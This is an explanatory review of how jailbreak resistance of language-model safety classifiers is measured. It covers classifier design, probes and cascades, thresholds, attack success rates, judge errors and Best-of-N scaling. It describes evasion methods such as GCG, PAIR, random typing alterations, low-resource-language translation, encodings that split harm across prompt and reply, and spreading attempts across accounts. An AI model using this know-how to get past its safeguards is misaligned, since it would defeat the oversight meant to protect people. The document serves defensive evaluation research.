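# How Many Attack Attempts Language-Model Safety Classifiers Withstand

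## What safety classifiers do and how attackers test them

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt, a response or a whole exchange as allowed or harmful. Companies run safety classifiers alongside large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, to keep users from getting help with harmful activities such as building biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. A guarded model is a language model whose inputs and outputs a classifier screens. A jailbreak is an input that gets a guarded model to give help its safeguards exist to block. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run classifiers on their commercial models and publish tests in which people or programs try to get past the classifiers.

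### Why a model trained to refuse gets a second check

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but unusual phrasing can defeat this training. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) say they build classifiers because current refusal training is not robust enough. In an automated test by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), reported in *Constitutional Classifiers*, an Anthropic model refused 14% of jailbreak attempts on its own and over 95% with classifiers added.

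Refusal training has improved since then. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that difference comes from the test, since attacker models wrote the prompts to break earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI still runs classifiers on Astra because the model did not refuse the remaining 8.5%, and an attacker can keep trying.

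A separate classifier is also easier to change than the model it guards. In June 2026, after a report of a bypass in its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported technique in under three weeks (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The classifier and the model's own refusals can fail on different inputs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers for this reason.

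### One request, from prompt to block

Suppose a user asks a chatbot a question about chemistry. An input classifier reads the prompt and gives it a score, which can be interpreted as an estimated probability of harm. If the score is above a set threshold, the system blocks the request before the guarded model writes anything. Otherwise, the guarded model starts to answer, streaming its text to the user one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

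An output classifier scores this response as it grows. In Sharma and colleagues' system, the classifier produced a new score at every token, estimating from the text so far whether the complete response would be harmful. The system stopped the stream once the score crossed the threshold. It cannot take back what the user has already read, so a flag (a classifier's decision that something is harmful) is less useful the later it comes.

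Systems differ in what they do after a classifier flags an exchange. On Astra, for higher-risk uses, a flag from the first classifier pauses the answer as it streams while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it resume. When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, the user is notified and gets an answer from a less capable Anthropic model, which has less knowledge that could be dangerous.

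Separate input and output classifiers can miss harm that shows only when the prompt and response are read together. For example, a prompt can set up a code that lets harmless words in the response carry harmful content. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found attackers exploiting this in the earlier Anthropic system and replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the response together with its prompt. It scores the prompt alone at first, then scores the exchange again as each batch of response tokens arrives. Serious breaks per query fell by about half. The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the old pair because a larger model had to read all the output.

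### Probes and cascades

Much of the later work went into bringing that cost down. A probe is a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes at each layer as it processes text, where other classifiers read the text itself. The simplest version is linear:

p(harmful) = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of activations at one token, w and b are values learned in training, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The guarded model has to compute x anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe on all of its layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

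A probe's weak point is how it combines scores across tokens. A single token can score high by accident, so Cunningham and colleagues average over 16 tokens at a time in training, which makes the probe respond to sustained evidence. But averaging over too much text can make a probe miss a harmful request. When Kramár and colleagues placed harmful requests inside long stretches of computer code, a linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of them, while a probe that scored short windows and kept the highest score missed 3%.

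Developers usually use a probe or another classifier that needs little compute to screen all traffic and pass suspicious cases to a classifier that needs more. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to escalating a customer's request to a manager. A false alarm at the first stage barely affects a harmless user, so the developer can let that stage escalate often. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cunningham and colleagues' probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. For escalated cases, the final score was 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the second classifier's score.

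Other developers divide the work differently. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. The language model handled about 8% of cases, and the combination made fewer weighted errors than either part alone, although the error bars are wide. Astra's first stage checks only whether a text concerns biology or cybersecurity, and a second model then reasons about the content and decides whether to block.

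A cascade helps attackers in one way, because the second stage never checks an exchange that the first scores as harmless. In one version of their system, Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their known attacks, and accepted that about 10% of all traffic would go on to the second stage, which uses more compute.

### The threshold and the false positive rate

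Every classifier of this kind trades off flagging harmless exchanges against missing attacks. In an invented example, a classifier receives 1,000,000 harmless exchanges and 1,000 attacks in a day. Its false positive rate is the share of the harmless exchanges that it flags.

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Attacks missed | Harmless exchanges flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 700 | 300 | 500 | 0.05% |
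| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

Every row uses the same classifier. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 200 more attacks but blocks 9,500 more harmless users, and at 0.5 only about one flag in twelve is for an attack. The setting in the bottom row stops every attack but is useless because it blocks everyone. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about defences in general, that one that refuses every request is trivially safe. A claim that a classifier "stops 90% of attacks" therefore means little without a figure for how much harmless traffic it also stops.

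Real results show the same pattern. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tried missed none of the attacks hidden in long prompts, but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. They also gave two versions of Google's Gemini model the same instructions for spotting cyberattack requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short attacks and flagged 14.1% of harmless security questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.0% and flagged 6.7%. Neither is simply more robust, so a developer's choice between them should depend on how much each kind of error matters. When setting thresholds, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless question that resembles an attack less than half as much as a miss.

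The choice of harmless traffic matters just as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1% of the harmless security questions but only 0.3% of ordinary short prompts, so one classifier can have two very different false positive rates. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess its own conversations. They report that it flagged 78% of those a stronger classifier classified as potentially harmful, at a false positive rate of 1%, ten times the WildChat setting. That rate may suit a system that helps to pick out conversations for human review, but a system that blocked users that often would be hard to use.

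Developers sometimes accept many false positives on purpose. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block anyway, and it gave Fable 5 a larger margin than any earlier model. At launch, the biology classifier blocked almost every biology question. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update in August cut these blocks by about 85%. For the update, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define harmful content, made new training data from them and retrained the classifier, rather than only moving its threshold. Anthropic says the classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use biology. It again chose a wide margin for the later Fable 5.1, though with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

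### Two barriers and two kinds of attack

An attack succeeds only if the guarded model complies and the classifier doesn't flag the exchange. If the model refuses 90% of an attacker's prompt variants, and the classifier flags 95% of the exchanges in which the model complies, then 10% × 5% = 0.5% of the variants succeed, or one in 200. Multiplying the rates works here only because the 95% was measured on exchanges in which the model complied. Multiplying rates from separate tests assumes that the model and the classifier fail independently. They may not, since a disguise that hides a request's purpose from the model may also hide it from the classifier.

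Disguise also makes the model's answers worse, so an attacker can get past both barriers and still get a poor answer. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguising methods to a benchmark of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other.

Published figures often cover only the model's refusals or only the classifiers, and such figures don't measure the chance of breaking the complete system. OpenAI switched off its production classifiers for the jailbreak evaluations in Astra's system card, so those results measure the model's refusals. For most of their data, Kramár and colleagues scored classifiers on prompts regardless of whether Gemini would have answered them.

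Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking, although the same companies test for both. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection someone else turns the model against its user by hiding instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. (OpenAI calls this "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct" for a user who tries to override the developer's instructions.) A classifier trained to recognise weapons questions may not flag a hidden instruction to forward a file, because the file and the forwarding are both ordinary and the problem is that the user never asked for it. The attacker's position also differs, since someone who plants text on a web page may never learn whether any model obeyed it. The number of attempts needed for one kind of attack is therefore a poor guide to the number needed for the other.

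### What the attacker can see

An attacker who has a classifier's weights, the learned numbers that define it, can run it on their own machine as often as the hardware allows and calculate which changes to an input would lower its score. Security researchers call this white-box access, and anyone can have it if the developer publishes the weights. White-box access helps attackers less with text than with images. An image can be changed by tiny amounts, but text changes a whole token at a time, and Rando and colleagues point out that this makes calculated attacks less effective.

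Seeing only the score still helps an attacker a great deal. Suppose the system blocks requests that score above 0.5, and a rewording lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.93. The system blocks both versions, but the attacker now knows that the rewording helped and can build on it. An attacker who learns only whether the system blocked each request can't tell which version came closer to getting through. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely, and less otherwise. If one variant in a hundred gets through, the average answer carries about 0.08 bits. An attacker with less feedback usually needs more attempts, because some of them go to finding out what a score would have shown directly.

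Users of commercial systems mostly get only this last kind of feedback, and sometimes less. When a chatbot declines a request, the user may not know whether the model refused or a classifier blocked it, and so which of the two to try to get around. Developers give more information to the testers they invite. The outside companies that tested Astra had what OpenAI calls grey-box access, with reports on which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. OpenAI's own testers could also read the model's hidden reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. OpenAI says this access makes jailbreaks easier to find than they would be from outside, so such tests probably understate how many attempts an equally skilled outsider would need.

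Withholding feedback does not help against an attacker who already has a working method. A technique that took one person months to develop can work for the next person on the first attempt. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks scores how easily someone can obtain a technique separately from how much effort it takes to use, and it gives techniques that are already public the full score for ease of access.

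### Why "how many attempts?" has no single answer

The number of attempts a classifier withstands depends on how success is defined, even when the attacker and the feedback stay the same. Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system of Cunningham and colleagues. They succeeded once in getting it to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, but never got it to answer all eight.

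The target can also change during an attack. Rando and colleagues complain that companies update their models without announcing it, so two testers may be attacking different systems under the same name. OpenAI also applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk, and suspends or bans some of them. An attacker who makes a hundred attempts from one account may therefore face stricter refusals or lose the account before finishing, while one who spreads them over a hundred new accounts might face only the standard settings.

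## What to count as an attempt and as a success

Suppose testers try each of 100 harmful requests 50 times against a guarded model. Of the 5,000 tries, 40 succeed, spread across 8 requests. If the testers count tries, the attack success rate (ASR) is 40 in 5,000, or 0.8%. If they count requests that succeeded at least once, it is 8 in 100, or 8%. Both figures are correct, and a reader who sees only "ASR" can't tell which the testers mean.

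The notation ASR@n removes the ambiguity. It stands for the share of harmful requests broken at least once within n attempts, so ASR@50 is 8% here. It can't be worked out from the rate per attempt, because the same 40 successes could have fallen differently:

| Where the 40 successes fall | Success rate per attempt | ASR@50 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 on one request | 0.8% | 1% |
| 5 on each of 8 requests | 0.8% | 8% |
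| 1 on each of 40 requests | 0.8% | 40% |

The testers did not find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most or all harmful requests in a domain, since every attempt failed on 92 of the 100 requests. Even an ASR@50 of 100% would not show that they had found one, because a different method might have worked on each request. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) compared the combined success of all versions of an attack with that of the best single version, for two families of attack on three models. The share of requests on which at least one version worked was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the share on which the best single version worked.

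An attacker who wants one dangerous answer has to get only one request past the classifier. The count of universal jailbreaks matters more when the attacker wants help through a long project and so needs a method that keeps working. Each study sets its own threshold for "universal", and that threshold can determine the result, as it did in Cunningham and colleagues' tests.

Most research on how to count attempts and successes has used small open-weight models without a separate classifier. Its figures show how much the counting method changes a result, but they provide little evidence of how many attempts a model with such a classifier can withstand.

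### When two rates are comparable

A published attack success rate usually counts requests rather than attacks, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They argue that rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and the tests measure those quantities accurately.

Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for an older one. These rates don't show which attack is better, because Huang and colleagues drew 392 replies per request and counted a success if the best one passed, while the older attack got a single reply. A request with a 1% chance of success on each reply would succeed at least once in 392 replies 98% of the time.

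A fairer test allows as many tries for the plain, unmodified request as for the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 replies to each plain request from Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, at a very high randomness setting. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of requests. In an earlier evaluation of the same model by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreak methods succeeded for 88% of requests with about 50 tries, while plain requests succeeded 31% of the time with one reply each. The two groups used different judges (the programs or people that decide whether an attack worked), so the five-point gap between 83% and 88% is only approximate. Much of the jailbreak's apparent advantage may have come from the extra tries.

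Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, also report a baseline, with one reply to each prompt. Eight open-weight models gave unsafe replies to 11.08% of plain requests and 18.65% of the same requests in jailbreak form, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. The baseline depends partly on how requests were selected, because the benchmark kept only those that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreak versions than to the plain requests, perhaps because they recognised the style of a jailbreak or didn't understand the disguised request.

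### The unit of effort

An "attempt" can be a query, a whole conversation, one version of a prompt or one step of an automated search. If an attacker sends 20 messages in a conversation and succeeds with the last, that counts as one attempt or 20, depending on whether the unit is the conversation or the query.

The difference can be much larger for automated attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran GCG, an attack that uses a model's weights to search for text to append to a request. For each request, the search took 250 steps and considered up to 512 candidates per step, or up to 128,000 in all. The attack then drew one final reply for the judge, which is one attempt if attempts are counted by final replies.

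The number of replies allowed per request can also affect which attack looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that keeps rewording a request, and it succeeded on 64% of 50 requests with up to 25 replies each. An attack that wraps the request in a fictional scenario succeeded on 32% with one reply each. When they limited both attacks to five replies per request, the fictional scenario succeeded on 66% and the rewording on 16%. The change also cut the rewording attack from five starting points to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

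Hours are a suitable measure of effort in tests with human attackers, although an expert gets more done in an hour than a beginner. Dollars make it possible to compare different methods, but prices change. The most informative unit is usually whatever the attacker would run out of first. That is likely to be computing power for someone who has the model's weights, while for a customer of a commercial system it may be queries or unbanned accounts.

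A simple way to combine effort with success is to divide one by the other, as *TRACE* (2026) does:

cost per success = average effort per request ÷ ASR

In the example of 100 requests, this gives 50 ÷ 0.08 = 625 tries per broken request. *TRACE* then divides the result by the same figure for an undefended model. If the undefended model needed 5 tries per broken request, attacks on the defended model would take 125 times as many tries. This average doesn't show how much the requests differ in difficulty. An attacker who wants one of the 8 weak requests would need about 10 tries, while one who wants any of the other 92 could make 625 tries and get nothing.

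### Building effort into the metric

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, keep the usual rate and take something off for each extra query. They give each request a score:

score = max(0, S − c × (K/N)²)

S is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. K is the number of queries after the first, N is the maximum number of queries the attack may use, and c sets the size of the penalty. They set c = 0.2, so a success on the first query scores 1 and a success that uses the full budget scores 0.8. The step-discounted rate is the average score over all requests. They discount later successes because every extra query gives the company another chance to notice the attack, although they did not test any detection system.

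They compared GCG with two other attacks, PAIR and PAP, on 100 requests. In PAIR, a second language model revises the prompt based on the target's replies. PAP rewords the request once. The table gives the ordinary success rate, then the discounted one.

| Attack and budget | Vicuna 7B | Mistral 7B | Zephyr 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, 250 steps | 54.0% → 45.3% | 46.0% → 39.0% | 53.0% → 45.1% |
| PAIR, 20 steps | 17.0% → 13.6% | 31.0% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 48.0% |
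| PAP, 1 step | 16.2% (no change) | 25.0% (no change) | 60.8% (no change) |

On Zephyr, PAIR and PAP look equally good before the discount, but PAP is almost 13 points ahead after it. The discount doesn't count steps the same way for every attack, however. Every PAIR score is exactly 0.8 times the ordinary rate, so each success was counted as taking the full 20 steps. GCG always ran all 250 steps, but the discount counted only those up to the point where its best text appeared. The formula also measures effort as a fraction of each attack's own budget, so using 20 queries out of 20 lowers the score by a fifth, while using 125 out of 250 lowers it by a twentieth. Readers can't work out the number of attempts from the discounted rate.

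Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure effort as computation. They estimate that a model with N parameters needs about 2NL arithmetic operations to process L tokens. For each attack step they add up the operations of the target, of any model that helps the attacker and of the judge, plus the cost of calculating gradients where the attack uses them. They then plot the share of requests broken against the average computation spent per request. Their main summary figure is the computation at which that share first reaches a chosen level τ:

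C@τ = the smallest C(λ) for which R(λ) ≥ τ

Here λ is the number of steps allowed, R(λ) is the share of requests broken within λ steps, and C(λ) is the average computation used by step λ. The value of τ is set at 50%.

Counting operations separates attacks that have the same ASR. On the open model Tulu 3 before its safety training, GCG, PAIR and a set of ready-made prompt templates all reached 100% within ten steps, but to break half the requests, GCG needed 59.3 trillion operations and the templates 9.2 trillion. The gap was wider on larger models. Between the smallest and largest of three Qwen2.5 models, the operations needed to break half the requests rose 20-fold for GCG (from 20.0 to 399.7 trillion) and 2.8-fold for templates (from 8.2 to 22.8 trillion). The templates still broke 94% of requests on the largest model within ten steps.

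Safety training had mixed effects. A version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training raised the computation needed for template attacks from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations, but GCG succeeded on 67% of requests within ten steps, compared with 36% on the ordinary version. These GCG results come from a very short search, since every attack was limited to ten steps, while Menon and Cheng allowed GCG 250.

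Computation is a good unit of effort for attackers who run the target themselves. A customer of a commercial system pays per query or per month, and the company's computers do most of the computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test a system with a separate classifier, so their measure has not yet been used to find how much computation a classifier adds to an attack.

### Any try or every try

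ASR@n counts a request as broken if any try succeeds. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, propose the opposite rule, under which a jailbreak counts only if every one of k checks finds harm:

CAS(r, k) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

Each r is 1 if the judge finds the reply harmful and 0 otherwise, so a single 0 makes the product 0. The two rules can give nearly opposite results. A jailbreak that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, but a 0.1% chance of succeeding all ten times.

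Monteuuis and colleagues found that going from one check to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 points across four attacks on five open models. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero, because the judge had been giving different verdicts on the same replies. The experiment therefore shows how noisy the judging was, but not whether a jailbreak that works once will work again. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the paper gives the number of test prompts as ten in one place and 1,000 in another.

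Any-try counting, which treats a request as broken if any reply succeeds, is the right rule for judging how many attempts a classifier withstands, because an attacker needs a dangerous answer only once. Every-try counting, which requires every reply to succeed, is useful for a jailbreak that strangers might copy, because reliability makes it more dangerous. A tester can use any-try counting and still accept a reply as a success only if several checks agree that it is harmful.

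### Judges that make mistakes

Reading every reply takes a lot of work, so most studies use automated judges. Some of these are safety classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which Monteuuis and colleagues used. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the classifier under test will tend to miss the attacks that got past that classifier.

The crudest judge searches for refusal phrases and counts every reply without one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues found that translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong succeeded 96.0% of the time by this standard, but 2.7% of the time when a language model scored how specific and convincing each answer was. They read 50 of the selected replies from one model and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

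They also sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2, 100 times each. The refusal-phrase judge counted 100% of the requests as broken, a trained classifier counted 80%, and the language model counted 50%. Their own informal reading gave about 42%.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of judging errors when each request gets one reply:

reported rate = T × a + F × (1 − a)

Here a is the true success rate, T is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and F is the share of failures that it counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if T is 76% and F is 16% for the first system, and T is 90% and F is 30% for the second.

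A judge's small errors matter most when the classifier is strong. Suppose 0.1% of attempts really succeed and the judge catches all of these, but also counts 1% of failures as successes. The reported rate is then about 1.1%, and ten of every eleven reported successes are false. Repeated attempts make this worse, because with 100 independent tries per request, the same judge would report at least one success for about 63% of requests even if no attack had worked. Testers of strong classifiers therefore need people to check the reported successes.

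*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges were only slightly better than chance. The test was hard because people labelled only replies that another automated judge had marked as harmful. That left out most obvious refusals, so accuracy over all replies would probably be higher. But the replies that a judge marks as harmful are the ones counted as successes in a reported success rate.

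Schwinn and colleagues correct a reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that people confirm. In one comparison, an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request had the highest rate before this correction and the lowest after it. They recommend collecting several apparent successes for each request instead of stopping at the first.

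### Replies that comply but are wrong

A judge can be right that a model complied and still overstate the harm, because the answer may not work. Schwinn and colleagues' labellers counted faulty instructions as harmful if the reply was an attempt to help. The MLCommons benchmark scores each reply separately on whether it treats harmful behaviour as acceptable and whether it gives information that helps someone do it. For most kinds of harm, a reply with the top score on either counts as unsafe, so the benchmark's 18.65% figure includes replies that endorse harm without providing useful help.

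Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, use a stricter standard. Their judge, SEAV, splits a reply into steps, checks each step by web search and checks that the order is workable. It then scores whether someone could reach the harmful goal by following the steps. They tested it on 154 replies in which models had answered harmful questions with deliberate errors. Five other automated judges counted between 57% and 96% of these replies as successful jailbreaks. SEAV counted 42%, so it also accepted many answers that were meant to be wrong.

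Wu and colleagues then applied SEAV to samples of replies that four existing benchmarks had recorded as successes. It rejected 51%, 35% and 22% of them on three benchmarks and none on the fourth. Nobody independently checked which judgments were right, so these figures measure disagreement with the original labels. SEAV also sometimes wrongly passes instructions that are correct but too vague to use.

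If someone asks how to make a biological weapon and gets detailed but faulty instructions, the system has still failed, because it should have blocked the exchange. Wu and colleagues accept that for requests like this, any answer short of a refusal may count as a failure. The most informative reports would give both how many exchanges got past the safeguards and how many gave real help. Anthropic's tests with human attackers fall between these two measures, because they grade answers against a rubric for detail.

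### What a report must state

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, call for testers to fix the number of attempts in advance. Otherwise, testers can stop when the result suits them. Their advice and that of the other researchers lead to a list of facts that a reader needs before using a success rate:

- Which versions of the model and classifier the testers attacked, with what settings, and how much harmless traffic the classifier flagged at those settings.
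- What the attacker could see, such as the weights, a score or only whether the system blocked the request.
- What one attempt was, how many the testers allowed per request and when they stopped. If an attack also used other models or a long search, the report should give that cost too.
- Which requests they used and whether answering them would do harm. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten "political activities" prompts from Chu and colleagues' evaluation and found only one whose answer would clearly break the policy that it was meant to test.
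- What counted as a success, and whether the rate is a share of attempts or of requests. A claim about universal jailbreaks needs its own bar.
- Who or what judged the replies, how many times, and how often people disagreed with the verdicts. The error rate should come from replies by the same system under the same attack. For an automated judge, the report should also give the version and temperature.
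- How often the plain requests succeeded with the same number of tries.

It also helps to publish the number of tries and successes for each request, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing records weren't detailed enough.

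## From the success rate of one attempt to the success rate of many

Testers can rarely afford as many attempts as a determined attacker, so they often estimate the effect of a long attack from a short test. The simplest estimate treats every attempt like a roll of the same die. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before, then one attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. In the remaining cases at least one succeeds:

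ASR@n = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 299. When p is small, this chance depends almost entirely on the number of attempts multiplied by p, so if a classifier cuts p to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success.

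The formula applies to a single request. If p is averaged over many requests, the formula overestimates the success rate of repeated attempts whenever some requests are harder to break than others.

### Requests that differ in difficulty

Suppose that attacks succeed 10% of the time on 10 of 100 requests and never succeed on the other 90. The average success rate is again 1%, but after 100 attempts on each request, attacks have succeeded on only those 10, so ASR@100 is 10% instead of 63%.

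In practice, difficulty varies more smoothly than this. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of p across requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1:

f(p) = p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) ÷ B(a, b)

Here a and b are positive numbers that set the shape, and B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The mean is a ÷ (a + b). A request with success rate p survives n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n, so the share of requests still unbroken is the average of (1 − p)^n over the distribution. Multiplying f(p) by (1 − p)^n only raises the second exponent from b − 1 to b + n − 1, which gives an exact answer:

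share unbroken = B(a, b + n) ÷ B(a, b)

The same quantity is also a product of n fractions, one for each attempt:

share unbroken = b/(a+b) × (b+1)/(a+b+1) × … × (b+n−1)/(a+b+n−1)

Each fraction is the chance that the next attempt fails on a request that has survived so far. After i failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is a ÷ (a + b + i). This chance falls as the attack goes on, because the easy requests break early and leave the hard ones. For large i it is close to a ÷ i. Adding these chances up to n gives roughly a × ln n, so the share of requests still unbroken shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−a). This is a power law, so every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unbroken share by the same factor, 10^(−a).

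If the success rate follows a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution, which also has a mean of 1%, the first attempt has a 1% chance of success. After 90 failures, the next attempt has a 0.1% chance, and after 990 failures, a 0.01% chance.

| Attempts per request | Requests broken if p is 1% for all | Requests broken if p follows Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% |
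| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

About 2% of the requests in this distribution have a success rate above 10%, while half have a rate below 1 in 16,000. An attacker would need about 95 billion attempts per request to succeed on 90% of them.

An attacker who doesn't care which request succeeds has a much better chance. Feng and colleagues point out that if every attempt goes to a new, randomly chosen request, the simple formula with the average p is correct again. If p follows a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution, 100 attempts have a 22% chance of producing at least one success when they all target the same request, and a 63% chance when each targets a different one.

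### Best-of-N and the power law

The power law first appeared in experiments. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues took 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and sent up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each to a range of models. They made only superficial changes to the typing and did not use failed attempts to guide later ones. An automated judge flagged harmful replies, and people then checked every apparent success. A reply counted as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

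| Model | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

A single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a test with one attempt would have made both models look almost unbreakable. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) add in the conference version of the paper that the method also works on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

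Hughes and colleagues found that a simple curve fitted most of their results:

−log(ASR@n) ≈ C × n^(−d)

The constants C and d differ between models. When ASR@n is close to 100%, −log(ASR@n) is almost equal to the share unbroken, so the curve agrees with the Beta model. At lower success rates the two differ. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −log(ASR@n) fell by 47% from 100 to 1,000 attempts and by 47% again from 1,000 to 10,000, as the curve predicts, while the share unbroken fell by 37% and then by 41%.

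Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used the same data to explain the curve. They found that each individual request follows the independence formula. They then proved that the average follows a power law only if the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(d−1). A Beta distribution has this shape near zero, with a in place of d. The explanation also fits the exception, Meta's Llama 3 8B, whose ASR rose faster than any power law. At least one attempt at every request succeeded within the budget, so there was no group of extremely hard requests to slow the rise.

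Other results from Hughes and colleagues also suggest that difficulty depends largely on the request. When they ranked requests by the number of attempts needed, the correlations between different models' rankings were mostly 0.6 to 0.8. The number of attempts needed for a given request still often varied by several orders of magnitude between runs.

These experiments give little information about separate classifiers. Hughes and colleagues switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would do the same, and left tests of input and output classifiers to later work. The closest they came to such a test was attacking Cygnet, a system from the company Gray Swan. Cygnet combines a Llama 3 model, trained to break off when it starts to produce harmful content, with other defences that the company has not disclosed. With up to 6,000 attempts per request, the standard attack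 succeeded on 5% of requests. After Hughes and colleagues changed the instructions they gave the system, the attack succeeded on 67%, according to the paper's text (a caption gives 86%). The defence had cut off 90% of the replies that the judge marked as harmful, but too late to stop some harmful information from getting out.

A classifier could change the shape of the curve as well as the success rate of the first attempt. It might flag every variant of one request and miss many variants of another, so repeated attempts would almost never succeed for some requests and would often succeed for others. No experiment here measured this effect.

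### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Hughes and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict ASR@10,000 for text. The predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. Across text, images and audio, the average error was 4.6 points, and the predictions were usually too low for models with a high final ASR.

Feng and colleagues start from fewer attempts. Their method, SABER, makes n attempts on each request, counts the successes and finds the a and b that make those counts most likely. It then extends the curve from the last measured point:

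share unbroken after N = share unbroken after n × (n/N)^a

For one attack on GPT-4.1 mini, for example, the fitted value of a was 0.37. With that value, 43% of the requests still unbroken after a given number of attempts should remain unbroken after ten times as many. If 25% of requests were unbroken after 100 attempts, about 11% would be unbroken after 1,000.

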